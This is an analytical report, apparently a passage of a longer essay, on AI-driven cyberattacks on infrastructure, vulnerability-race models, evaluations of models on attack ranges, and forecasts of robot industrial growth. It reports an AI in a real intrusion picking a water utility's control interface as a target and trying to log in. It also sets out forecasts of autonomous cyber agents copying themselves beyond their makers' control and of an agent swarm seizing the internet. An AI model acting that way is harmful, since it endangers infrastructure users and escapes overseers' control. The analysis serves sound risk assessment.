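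The 2015 attack in Ukraine gave the attackers a good deal of control, but it was slow and its effects were brief. NotPetya, a destructive program that Russia released through Ukrainian accounting software in 2017, spread much further and faster, but it also escaped to companies around the world, including Russian ones. Drawing on five Russian disruptive operations in Ukraine, Maschmeyer concludes in the Modern War Institute's *The Myth of Cyberwar and the Realities of Subversion* that such operations will have modest strategic value.

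Jason Healey, a cyber conflict scholar, objected in Lawfare that this assessment ignored several key factors (Healey 2022). Maschmeyer (2022) replied that states can use cyber operations in many settings but remain subject to the trilemma wherever they rely on secret access. He added that the operations tend to become less effective as a state's goals become more important and urgent. If he is right, they would be a poor way to win a war. But his evidence comes from five operations that human teams carried out for one country, which cannot establish how AI agents will perform.

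AI probably relaxes the limit on speed the most, because it can do much of the preparation, such as reading stolen manuals, far faster than people can. Some of the delay is organisational, however. A War on the Rocks article attributes the slowness of US Cyber Command, which conducts American military cyber operations, to a structure designed for patient intelligence work. Faster preparation will not help much if an operation still waits weeks for permission.

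Agents make it easier to attack more targets, but severe damage at each one still requires a good understanding of the machinery. An AI could learn some of this from stolen plans or by building a simulation of the plant. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, predicts that simulations will reduce failed attacks by advanced groups without making less skilled groups much better. The paper predates today's agents, which can supply more of the skill those groups lack. However, a simulation built from incomplete documents can still be wrong about a safety device that would stop the attack.

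Control looks hardest to automate because the attacker cannot rehearse on the rival's real grid without revealing itself, and thousands of fast agents make more mistakes that defenders might notice. An agent's ability to react quickly when a system behaves unexpectedly should help.

Bahrami and colleagues expect a larger effect, arguing that the trilemma reflects the limits of human operators. They say an AI system could watch a target continuously, keep several ways in and replace any that it lost. Several of them work for companies that sell AI security products or services. The group acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether AI breaks the trilemma or only makes its trade-offs less severe. They also propose comparing the speed of attack with the speed of recovery. If attackers can strike again before repairs are finished, a technically reversible effect could last indefinitely.

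To keep the power off for much of the time, attackers would have to strike again soon after each repair. If crews need six hours to restore power, an attack every six months would leave customers without electricity about 0.1 percent of the time, while an attack six hours after each repair would leave them without it half the time. But once alerted by the first attack, the grid's operators could disconnect the control systems and run the grid by hand, less efficiently, while they looked for the intruders. AI would have to defeat those emergency measures as well as the original defences.

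### Tests of AI on industrial control systems

Besides its simulated company networks, AISI has built a range called "Cooling Tower" for attacks on an industrial control system. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes the attack as having seven steps. In April 2026 the first version of Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete it. The model got stuck on the ordinary computer systems that came first, so AISI cautioned that the failure did not show it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. GPT-5.5 failed for the same reason, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

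In May 2026, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had done so. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. As in "The Last Ones", nobody defended the network and the model started inside it. The result weakens any claim that industrial systems are beyond AI, but it gives little evidence of how a model would perform against a real power station, where the equipment may be unfamiliar and a wrong guess may alert the staff.

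Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models in a large-scale compromise of Mexican government organisations, including a municipal water and drainage utility, according to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*. Nobody had told the AI to look for industrial equipment, but it identified a control interface as a valuable target and recommended trying to log in. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026) reports that the AI then tried to log in itself and failed. The attacker therefore got some of a specialist's judgement about where to look without needing to be a specialist, but did not get control of any pumps.

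### The race to find and repair flaws

The same AI that helps attackers find vulnerabilities can help defenders repair them. Which side gains more depends partly on how many vulnerabilities each has already found, as Garfinkel and Dafoe show with a simple model.

Suppose a piece of software has *N* vulnerabilities. Attackers find *A* of them and defenders find *D*, with both sides searching at random and independently. Defenders repair everything they find. The chance that they have missed any given vulnerability is (N − D)/N, so attackers can expect to hold

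A × (N − D)/N

vulnerabilities that still work. If both sides find the same share *x*, attackers alone hold x(1 − x) of the total. That is 9 percent when each side finds a tenth of the flaws, 25 percent when each finds half, and 9 percent again when each finds nine-tenths. Better tools help attackers at first, because the two sides rarely find the same flaws. Later they help defenders, who run out of flaws to miss.

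The later stage brings safety only if someone installs the repairs. Suppose repairs exist for 90 percent of the flaws and a utility installs half of them. Attackers who have also found 90 percent of the flaws can then use 0.9 × (1 − 0.45), or about 50 percent of the total. They can use slightly more if they also find flaws by studying the published repairs, as the exploit_agent system did.

| Share of flaws each side finds | All repairs installed | Half installed | Half installed, and attackers learn from the repairs |
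|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 9.5% | 14% |
| 50% | 25% | 37.5% | 50% |
| 90% | 9% | 49.5% | 54% |

With half the repairs installed, the simple model no longer has a turning point, and attackers' holdings keep rising until both sides have found everything. If a utility installs a share *p* of the repairs, the holdings peak at x = 1/(2p), which is below 1 only if p is above one half. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies Garfinkel and Dafoe's reasoning to organisations that are slow to adopt new defences. Utilities are often slow because an update may require them to stop equipment that customers depend on, and some old controllers no longer receive updates.

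The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the race, but software companies release new code every day, and AI now writes much of it. It also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. Garfinkel and Dafoe think two sides using automated tools may find more of the same flaws than two sides relying on people, which would favour defenders.

Old evidence on how often attackers and defenders find the same flaws favours attackers. Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* reports a model in which the two sides had only 9 percent of flaws in common in young software and 0.8 percent in mature products. If they discovered flaws independently, such a small overlap would suggest that defenders had found very few of them and were still in the early stage, where better tools help attackers. But these estimates describe a time when people did most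 of the searching.

More recent results suggest that defenders could get much further. In the 2025 final of a competition run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, automated systems found 86 percent of the flaws that the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code, up from 37 percent a year earlier. Bahrami and colleagues report that the systems repaired 68 percent of all the planted flaws. If attackers independently found 86 percent too, they could still exploit about 28 percent after those repairs, or 12 percent if defenders had repaired everything they found. Real software may be harder to secure, since nobody knows how many flaws it contains.

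Proponents of a decisive lead also have unequal progress in mind, and in that case it matters a great deal who gets the best model first. If a leading state's AI finds 90 percent of the flaws in a rival's software while the rival finds 30 percent, the leader is left with 63 percent of the flaws, all unknown to the rival. If the defender has the better AI and the rates are reversed, the attacker is left with only 3 percent.

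Project Glasswing was Anthropic's attempt to give defenders that head start. In April 2026, the company withheld Mythos Preview from general release and gave access to selected companies and maintainers of important software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable model. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes a model that can find more than ten thousand vulnerabilities in networks that people had thought highly secure. That figure doesn't show whether defenders are close to the safer end of the curve, because the total number of vulnerabilities is unknown.

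To benefit from the head start, utilities also have to install the repairs. Suppose Glasswing lets defenders find 90 percent of the flaws, while attackers find 30 percent unaided. If a utility installs only half of the repairs and attackers learn about the flaws from the rest, they can still use about 48 percent of the flaws. If it installs every repair, they can use only 3 percent. Help with installing updates may therefore protect a water company with old equipment and two computer specialists more than a better model for finding flaws would. Glasswing should help cloud services and phones much more, because their makers can install repairs on most devices within days.

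### Disabling many targets at once

To cripple a country, an attacker would need access to many important systems on the same day. Suppose it gains a foothold at each of 100 utilities and loses 10 percent of its remaining footholds each month as systems change or defenders find them. After a year it has 100 × 0.9^12, or about 28. If half of those produce an outage when used, it disables about 14 utilities. To still have 100 footholds after a year without replacing any, it would need to start with about 355.

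The attacker could instead replace the roughly ten footholds it loses each month. This used to take a lot of skilled labour, but AI agents could make it routine. However, each new break-in risks exposing the whole campaign. If that risk is 1 percent each time, 120 replacements in a year carry about a 70 percent chance of exposure. AI that makes individual intrusions easier but leaves more traces might therefore make a long-planned attack less likely to succeed. A state that attacked without waiting a year would lose fewer footholds but have less time to learn about the equipment.

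The results also depend heavily on whether the targets fail independently. If each of 100 utilities has a separate 28 percent chance of remaining open to attack, the attacker will almost always have access to about 19 to 37 of them and has practically no chance of reaching all 100. If instead all 100 use the same product, and a single flaw in it has a 28 percent chance of surviving until the attack, the average number reached is the same, but the attacker has a 28 percent chance of reaching every utility and a 72 percent chance of reaching none.

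Shared products offer the most realistic route to a sudden, very large disruption. The Viasat attackers used one management system to reach tens of thousands of modems, and NotPetya spread from one accounting program. Relying on a shared product is also risky for attackers, because its maker can close every opening with one fix. Attackers who get into many utilities through shared office software may also be unable to cause the same physical damage at each one, because the utilities may have very different pumps, switches and safety systems.

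An attacker might not need to disable every utility, because power grids are physically connected and losing a few large substations at the wrong moment could black out a much wider area. An AI that understood the grid well could look for the combinations of substations and timing that would cause this. Keeping the power off afterwards would be harder. A brief blackout on the first night of an invasion could still help the invading army a great deal, but it would not by itself make a large country surrender.

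### Two forecasts

In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) forecast that states will build autonomous cyber agents to attack infrastructure and may lose control of them. The agents would copy themselves across many networks and divide their work among hijacked machines. Defenders could never be sure they had removed the last copy. Dubber and Lazar expect these agents to become a problem long before superintelligence does, because they think AI tools can already perform, with little or no help, every stage of an attack except the last.

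Dubber and Lazar's forecast about autonomy has held up well. Since they wrote it, agents have taken over realistic simulated networks unaided, and attackers have used at least one system that finds and exploits flaws without a human. However, the last stage matters most for disabling infrastructure, and they call autonomous decision-making at that point "the weakest link". Their worked example ends with an agent wiping an electoral commission's records, which would be serious but doesn't require the agent to understand physical equipment such as a turbine.

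They respond to doubts about reliability by arguing that machines can interpret computer networks more easily than battlefields, because network traffic follows published rules and carries its own labels. They also point out that NotPetya and an earlier worm called WannaCry did more than $14 billion of damage without any ability to adapt. This is a good argument about spreading between computers, but it is much weaker for industrial equipment, where the traffic may show that a valve has opened but not what the water behind it will do. The two worms mostly destroyed or locked data, and the companies they hit recovered.

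Dubber and Lazar also acknowledge that running a large model across scattered, unreliable machines would be slow and difficult, but they expect engineers to solve this within a few years. They propose separate networks, manual controls, paper records and other backups that do not depend on computers, which would limit the damage in the meantime. They concede that many operators have not adopted these measures, either because of the cost or because they trust their existing defences too much. The forecast is therefore more plausible for countries that have given up their manual fallbacks.

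In September 2026, Amodei expressed a shorter-term and more dramatic worry. He said a swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet in 6 to 12 months, or between March and September 2027. He thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. He presented this as a worry rather than a prediction, and it depends on developers failing to improve their safeguards.

The worry is partly reasonable, because a capable swarm could probably hijack a large number of badly protected devices within Amodei's period, and might hijack new ones faster than owners could clean the old ones. Millions of home routers, cameras and neglected servers have weak passwords or known flaws, and criminals have assembled very large botnets from them with much simpler software. The newest models can also find previously unknown flaws.

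Taking over the entire internet would require much more than that, because it includes the networks of cloud companies, banks and armed forces, which have skilled defenders and many different kinds of equipment. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but not in fully hardened ones. The model also scored 52 percent on evasion, barely above the 51 percent of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Evasion matters because a botnet that cannot hide is easier to remove. Most hijacked devices could not run such a model, so the swarm would also need powerful computers, which defenders could look for and shut down. It would be unwise to rule the forecast out, because six to 12 months is enough time for another generation of models, but the published tests do not come close to showing this level of capability.

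Even if Amodei is right, the botnet he describes would mainly give the swarm control of computers. The swarm could use them to overload websites, steal data or disrupt business on a very large scale, and some of those disruptions would reach infrastructure. Hundreds of billions of dollars of damage would be many times what WannaCry and NotPetya caused together. But the damage would fall on every country with an internet connection, including the one whose company built the agents, so a state that wanted to defeat a particular rival would need a weapon it could target.

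## How fast robots could build more robots

The slow version of the claim depends on robots taking over the work in factories, mines and building sites to make more robots. In two analyses of this loop, robots and the industry that supports them could at first double about once a year. The analyses differ on whether the doubling time would later fall to days. Both start from the point when AI can do physical work about as well as people can, which it cannot yet do.

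### Why the workforce limits growth

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025), of the research organisation Forethought, expect many kinds of machines in many factories to make parts for one another, so that the whole collection can reproduce but no single robot can. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* traces the loop for computer chips: robots mine the raw materials, transport them, build the chip factories and run them, and the chips train AI that designs better robots.

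At present, industry cannot fully reproduce itself because it can make everything it needs except workers. Epoch AI's 2023 review, *Explosive Growth from AI*, identifies labour as probably the only key input that an economy cannot readily increase as it grows. Rich countries consume most of what they produce partly because they would have no workers to staff extra factories.

If robots filled the gap, each year's output could go into enlarging the next year's capacity, and growth would compound:

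output(t) = output(0) × 2^(t/T)

Here *t* is the elapsed time and *T* is the doubling time. Over ten years, output grows 1,024-fold if the doubling time is one year and 32-fold if it is two years. At today's 3 percent annual growth, it rises by about a third over the same period.

### The fastest rate at which an economy can copy itself

In the 1930s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest growth an economy can sustain if it has to make all its own inputs. For each good, his method divides the amount the economy has at the end of a period by the amount it used at the start. The good with the lowest ratio limits growth, because production of everything else will soon run short of it. Growth is fastest when effort is divided between activities so that this lowest ratio is as high as possible. *Typical properties of optimal growth in the Von Neumann expanding model*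 calls this highest value ρ*, and an economy expands only if ρ* is above 1.

Suppose, for example, that an economy contains only robots and machines, and that nothing wears out. A team of one robot and two machines can make either two robots or four machines in a year.

An economy with 100 robots and 200 machines can form 100 teams, each with one robot and two machines. If 50 teams make robots and 50 make machines, they produce 100 robots and 200 machines in a year, doubling the stock of both. If 75 teams made robots instead, the number of robots would grow 2.5-fold but the number of machines only 1.5-fold, and many of the new robots would stand idle for lack of machines. This economy therefore grows fastest with an even split.

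If people did the robots' work, and there were only 100 of them, the teams could still make 400 machines in a year, but there would be nobody to operate them.

Growth also depends on the starting mix of robots and machines. With 100 robots but only 40 machines, the economy can form just 20 teams. They spend the first year making 80 machines, for a total of 120. In the second year there are 60 teams, and if 20 of them make robots and 40 make machines, the economy ends up with 140 robots and 280 machines. From then on it doubles every year. The number of robots takes about two and a half years to double the first time because the economy first has to make up its shortage of machines.

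In general, if an economy has long enough to grow, the best plan is to move quickly to the mix of goods that grows fastest, whatever the economy is meant to produce in the end. *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012) calls these results turnpike theorems, after the way drivers make a detour to reach a motorway.

### Binder's calculation for the United States

Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, applies von Neumann's method to real data in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean AI that can do the work humans can do at a competitive cost.

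Binder's data come from input-output tables, which list what every industry buys from every other. An entry for aluminium smelting, for example, might show how much electricity, ore and machining it takes to make a dollar's worth of aluminium. Other tables list the buildings and equipment each industry owns. He uses the US government's 2017 tables, the most recent detailed set, which covers 402 industries. He replaces the workers with robots and computer chips, then calculates the mix of industries that could expand fastest.

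He finds that a fully automated economy using 2017 production methods could double its output roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for the time it takes to build things. If the economy reinvested only half its output and people consumed the rest, output would double every 20 months.

Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, shows how much each allowance matters. It uses 398 industries and gives annual growth rates, from which these doubling times follow:

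| Allowance added at each step | Plants run as they do today | Plants run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing workers costs nothing | 14 months | 10 months |
| Robots and chips cost what Binder expects | 15 months | 11 months |
| Mining gets costlier and fossil fuels are replaced | 16 months | 12 months |
| Construction and delivery take time | 18 months | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 36 months | 26 months |

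The level of consumption makes the largest difference to how fast robots could build more robots, and it is a political choice. A government preparing for war could restrict consumption, as governments did in the Second World War.

The cost of robots matters more than Binder's article suggests. He writes that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly, but his technical results show it lengthening the doubling time from about 11 months to 18 if plants run day and night, and from 15 months to 25 if they run as they do today. Growth would still be extraordinarily fast by historical standards, but a country with these higher costs would be at a large disadvantage in a race against one without them.

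Binder gets similar results for other industrial countries, using coarser data: 1.3 years for the United States, 1.8 for Germany and 1.0 for France. China matters most for the military claim, but he told a reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* that he could not find reliable Chinese data. He would expect somewhat faster growth there because Chinese industry uses more labour and less machinery.

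These speeds all assume an economy that already has the right mix of industries, and the American economy is far from it. To reach the fastest-growing mix, machinery would have to rise from 1.1 percent of output to 17 percent, and construction from under 5 percent to almost 20. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models this change while holding people's consumption at today's level. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months because so little is made now. Electricity output grows most slowly because power stations need a lot of equipment and the sector is already large. Binder treats electricity output as the best single measure of the size of the economy, and finds that it doubles in about four years and again in about two more. The number of robots grows from almost none to tens of millions within a few years.

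Binder assumes that AGI already exists and that no other technology improves. The second assumption makes his estimate cautious, since AGI would presumably invent new technology. But he also assumes that the economy invests in the best possible way from the first day, with no bubbles, failed factories or disputes over land. His four-year estimate is therefore closer to what an excellent planner could achieve than to a forecast.

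Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, comments that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. This is fair, because the calculation starts after the most uncertain step. In 2023, before most of the recent progress in AI, Epoch AI put the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth by the end of this century at about even.

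### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

Davidson and Hadshar call their analysis a rough research note. They expect machines to automate physical work later than mental work, partly because documents record how people do mental tasks, while data about physical tasks are expensive to collect. Physical automation would also grow more slowly, because a developer can run millions of copies of a new AI model as soon as it is trained, but building millions of robots would take years.

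In the first stage Davidson and Hadshar describe, AI directs human workers, using sensors to monitor each one and give advice in real time. It also reorganises whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that output could rise about tenfold. They multiply a factor of two for better workers, three for better-run firms and two for office workers who move into manual jobs.

The tenfold figure looks too high. Binder also allows for better management, but he assumes AI could close only about a third of the measured productivity gap between factories. The rest reflects factors such as location, pricing and errors in the data. Ten times as much physical output would also need far more steel and electricity, and in Binder's model, doubling the electricity supply takes years.

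In the second stage, robots replace the workers. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first doubling time in two ways, one of which compares the value of what factories produce with what the factories cost. American manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all of that output were new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could cut this to a year or less.

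The other method is to calculate how soon a robot pays for itself. A robot that works day and night and is twice as productive as the average labourer might do $240,000 of work a year. If it costs $100,000, it earns that back in five months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reaches a similar figure and adds that outside investors could make the number of robots grow even faster. Binder assumes a $30,000 robot and a wage of $30 an hour, and gets six weeks.

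Payback times are a poor guide to doubling times. They rely on today's wages, which would fall once robots were plentiful. A robot's price also includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it, because the factory will make robots for many years. Doubling the number of robots every year would mean paying for a new set of factories every year too. Davidson and Hadshar correct for this and estimate a doubling time of one to two years, or about one year once AI replaces the engineers and managers. Their conclusions vary a little, from "on the order of a year" in the main text to "a few years" at the end of the appendix.

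The third stage is nanotechnology, in which atomic-scale machines build things. Small objects are quicker to build than large ones, and small organisms reproduce faster. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar take this as evidence that very small machines could eventually double in days or weeks. They acknowledge that the machines, unlike fruit flies, would have to be able to make everything else in a modern economy as well as copies of themselves.

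### Learning curves

Davidson and Hadshar also reach very short doubling times with a separate argument based on *learning curves*, the pattern in many industries where cost falls by a fixed share each time cumulative output doubles. If robots cost half as much to make, the same factories can make twice as many, so the growth rate doubles.

The result depends on how many doublings it takes to halve the cost. The cited studies give 1 to 2.5 doublings for hardware, 2 to 10 for energy and about 3 for the economy as a whole. Computer chips are an exception at 0.2. The only estimate found for robots is one doubling, from the investment firm ARK Invest, which does not publish its raw data. The analysis uses a range of one to five.

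They then estimate how many robots the Earth could support. If 5 percent of the sunlight reaching the planet powered robots that used 100 watts each, as a human body does, there could be 10^14 of them. (Binder assumes about 1,000 watts per robot, which would allow only a tenth as many.) Fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots existed when they wrote, so the number could double about 30 times. Starting from a doubling time of one year, the learning curve gives the following:

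| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Fall in cost with each doubling | Doubling time near the limit | Total time to get there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13% | About 6 days | About 10 years |
| 3 | 21% | About 9 hours | About 6 years |
| 1 | 50% | Less than a second | About 2 years |

The last column comes from adding up the doubling times. In the middle row, the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take half a year each, and so on, so the total is 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + ... years, which never exceeds six. The formula clearly leaves out something important, since it implies that the world would go from 100,000 robots to 100 trillion in six years.

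Davidson and Hadshar point out that if some kind of factory or infrastructure gets cheaper more slowly than robots do, it will hold back everything else. The learning curves also come from industries that grew far less than a billionfold, and nobody knows whether the pattern would continue. The estimates in hours and seconds are therefore weak evidence. It is still reasonable to expect robots to get cheaper as factories make more of them, and the first few doublings may well come faster as a result.

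### Why the two analyses differ

The two analyses give nearly the same estimates for an automated economy with today's technology. Their overall estimates differ because Binder assumes technology stays fixed, while Davidson and Hadshar assume it improves with every doubling. Davidson and Hadshar also assume that the economy reinvests all its output. One of them noted in the discussion below *The Industrial Explosion* that people now consume about 80 percent of output, and that doublings would take five times as long if this continued.

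In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder relaxes his assumption slightly by letting the automated economy choose among existing production methods. It no longer needs offices, and it can use cheap machines that wear out quickly, because a machine built to last 30 years makes little sense in an economy that doubles every year. It can also bring back older methods, such as those of a 1947 steel mill, which needed many more workers than a modern one but less equipment. That saves money once labour is cheap. With these changes the doubling time falls to between four and eight months, and Binder doubts that existing methods could make it much shorter.

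Construction time is one obstacle. Suppose new equipment takes *L* years to start working, and that without this delay the economy would grow at rate *a*. Its actual growth rate *g* satisfies

g = a × e^(−gL)

With Binder's a = 0.79 per year and a delay of half a year, the growth rate g is about 0.59 per year, so the economy doubles every 14 months. If the factories became ten times as productive, the economy would grow only about four times as fast, doubling every three and a half months. For it to double every week with the same delay, the factories would have to be about three billion times as productive. Weekly doubling therefore requires machines that are ready for use within days, which is why Davidson and Hadshar's shortest doubling times depend on nanotechnology.

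That makes the later estimates much more speculative than the first ones. The estimate of about a year is based on data from existing factories, whereas doubling in days would require machines nobody has designed. The argument that a lead could be decisive does not necessarily depend on the faster figure. Binder calculates that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year would mean four times the production.

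### What could slow the loop

Some tasks may be hard to automate. Binder replies that workers freed from other tasks could do them. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, and by then AI would probably have learned the remaining tasks. This argument is strong if few tasks remain, but if people still had to do a third of the work, output could only triple. It also assumes that displaced workers, such as accountants, could quickly learn the tasks robots can't do, which may be the most skilled manual work.

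Companies may also be slow to adopt the technology. Binder thinks this would delay the explosion by a few years at most, which matters little when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That argument is reasonable if the question is whether the explosion will happen at all, but it is weak for a military rivalry, because a leader that takes three years longer than expected to build its factories may lose its lead. Binder also points out that generative AI spread faster than the personal computer or the internet, but people didn't have to build factories to start using chatbots.

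Limits on energy and materials are more likely to slow growth than stop it. Mining is only about 1 percent of output, so it could become several times more expensive without much effect. Copper is the most worrying of the common metals. Binder estimates that copper mines would need about twice as much equipment per tonne as they do today if the economy were five times its present size, and over three times as much if it were ten times the size. Aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses, though motors and cables would be somewhat bulkier. Oil is scarcer, and cheap reserves would run out once the economy had grown severalfold. An economy that switched to solar or nuclear power would take closer to two years than one to double.

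One of Binder's calculations for solar power assumes batteries that last four hours. A reader objected that this is far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed. Another reader suspected that the most advanced chips would be the real bottleneck, because chip factories are complex and slow to build. Binder answered that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, but admitted that he had not investigated this in detail. Something that makes up a small share of total cost can still be hard to expand. If chip production doubled every three years, robots that needed those chips could not double every year for long, unless each chip could control more robots.

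Governments could ban the build-out or tax it heavily. Binder expects competition to defeat such restrictions, because robot factories could go almost anywhere and the first country to allow them would become much richer. This is a good argument that somebody would eventually build them, but it doesn't show that any particular country would do so quickly. Factories need land, power lines and permits, and local opposition can delay these for years even when the national government supports the project.

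Another reader asked who would buy all this output, since people do not want a new car every other day. Consumer demand might well run out long before production reached its physical limits, but as a third reader replied, governments in an arms race would keep buying. The objection is therefore weaker for weapons than for almost any other product.

### From writing code to handling objects

AI is already very good at writing software but much worse at physical tasks such as using a screwdriver. Binder argues that this gap will close once AGI arrives, because an AI able to do every job that people do remotely would also be able to control a robot. Some of those jobs, such as mechanical engineering and animation, require spatial reasoning and an understanding of how objects move, and he thinks these skills would transfer to robotics.

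He also argues that robot bodies are not the main obstacle. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for more than 50 years. People have handled radioactive material with remotely controlled machines since the late 1940s, and later used such machines to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch, so a capable mind can evidently do a lot with crude hands.

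These examples show that skilled work doesn't require a perfect mechanical hand, but a human brain provided the control in every case, so they don't show that AI can do so. The brain draws on years of physical experience, while AI has no supply of data on physical tasks comparable to the text from which it learned to write. Binder also notes that remote control was worthwhile only where a person could not be present, which suggests that it was slower or more expensive than working by hand.

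According to Binder's August 2026 article, language models can now operate robot arms, fly drones and program robot dogs. Developers have also trained AI on recordings of people controlling robots remotely, and the resulting systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes using ordinary cameras and simple grippers. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid robot, the G1, for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly hopes to sell a full-sized one for $20,000.

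This evidence is modest, and it comes from someone arguing that automation will spread quickly. Mistakes with laundry and cardboard also do little harm, whereas a badly fitted bearing may ruin a machine. Binder gives no figures for how fast the robots work, how often they fail or how they cope with unfamiliar parts, which one would need to judge whether robots could staff a factory. He acknowledges in his technical series that current models may lack dexterity, and expects advanced AI to solve this straightforwardly.

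He may be right, since AI could speed up robotics research a great deal. But robots would still have to practise on real objects or on simulations accurate enough to replace them, and more thinking would not make physical tests run faster. A country could therefore have superhuman AI programmers for several years before it had competent robot mechanics. During that time it would remain in Davidson and Hadshar's first stage, where the number of available factory workers limits how many robots it can build.

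## What limits robot and drone production today

Until robots can do most factory work, human workers and existing suppliers limit how fast production can grow. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, estimates that growth rate. It mostly leaves out robots that build robots and assumes that ordinary engineers and managers run the factories, so its estimates apply to the period before an industrial explosion.

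### Output in 2025

| Type | Output in 2025 | Doubling time on the 2022–2025 trend |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | About 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | About 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | About 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | About 33 million | About 3.5 years |
| Drones | About 16 million | About 2.7 years |

If humanoid output kept doubling every six months, it would reach about 65 million a year in 2031, but Denain and Rivière doubt that it will. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. Most buyers also want humanoids for research or marketing, because the robots can do little useful work. Epoch AI found elsewhere that robots typically work 3 to 10 times slower than people, and that developers rarely show them coping with new tasks. A company that buys two humanoids for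 marketing will not necessarily buy 2,000 to staff a warehouse. Still, the trend is some evidence that output can keep growing, since manufacturers have barely begun to invest in automated production lines for humanoids.

Four-legged robots are a better guide because companies already use them for inspection and security. Chinese manufacturers have undercut the American company Boston Dynamics by more than 90 percent, and the cheapest models now cost about $1,600. Unitree leads the Chinese manufacturers, with about 40 percent of the world market.

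### Factories and workers

Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production of cars in eight months. Denain and Rivière put the best case for building a robot factory in China at six to nine months, though 10 to 12 months is more typical there. In most Western countries, a comparable plant takes two years or more.

Western companies could save much of that time by converting car plants. Ford converted its 3-million-square-foot Louisville plant from combustion-engine to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months. Denain and Rivière estimate that a complete refit would take 6 to 10 months, nearly as short as the time China needs to build a new factory. But companies can convert only the plants that carmakers can spare.

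Denain and Rivière estimate that making ten million humanoid robots a year would require about 110 million square feet of factory space, roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. They base this on RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot plant where the American company Agility aims to make 10,000 humanoids a year. They assume the plant could reach 60 percent of that target, or about 0.09 robots per square foot a year, close to the figure for cars. Building the 20 plants would take about 40,000 workers, and running them would take another 40,000 to 120,000.

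These numbers may be optimistic. RoboFab makes at most 500 robots a year today, a twelfth of what the estimate assumes, though this may reflect a lack of orders. Agility plans to employ 500 people there. At that number of workers per square foot, 110 million square feet would need almost 800,000 workers, more than six times the top of the range. Larger factories should need fewer people per robot, so the actual number is probably much lower. Most of the jobs don't require advanced skills, and companies could train people while builders finish the plants, so staffing is unlikely to be the first thing to limit production.

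### Reducers and other parts

*Precision reducers*, the gearboxes between a robot's motors and its joints, would run out first. Electric motors spin fast but produce little torque, or turning force. A reducer with a ratio of 100 to 1 turns the joint once for every 100 turns of the motor and, ignoring friction, multiplies the torque by 100, so a small motor can lift a heavy leg. The gears must also fit together with almost no play, because a small error at the hip becomes a large one at the foot.

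A humanoid typically contains 20 to 40 reducers. The fairly simple design in the report has six planetary reducers, which suit heavily loaded joints such as the thighs, and four cycloidal ones, which are common in elbows. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year. Each figure implies the same cap:

3,000,000 / 6 = 2,000,000 / 4 = 500,000 humanoids a year

This cap is about 30 times the output of 2025 but only five doublings away, so manufacturers would reach it in two and a half years at the present rate. The cap also assumes that nobody else gets any reducers, but makers of industrial arms need them too.

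Other shortages would follow soon after. Current supplies of torque sensors and high-resolution encoders, which measure a joint's position, would each support about 1.25 million humanoids a year. Servo motors would support about 4.5 million. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about eight times the current output of sensors and encoders. Denain and Rivière think they probably underestimated the supply of these parts, because manufacturers publish little about their output. Cameras, bearings, batteries and wiring are plentiful worldwide.

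Reducer production is easier to expand than chip production because reducers require micrometre rather than nanometre precision and can be made without clean rooms. Current plans suggest output will at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030. Denain and Rivière consider a 10- to 30-fold increase plausible if demand surges. Some of the added output would go into better hands. Tesla's current Optimus robot has roughly 50 actuators, or powered joints, in each hand, and if most manufacturers copied it, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more.

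### How much a sudden demand speeds things up

Denain and Rivière also looked at past jumps in demand. The table gives the factor by which output grew each year before and after each jump.

| Case | Before | After | Increase in the growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
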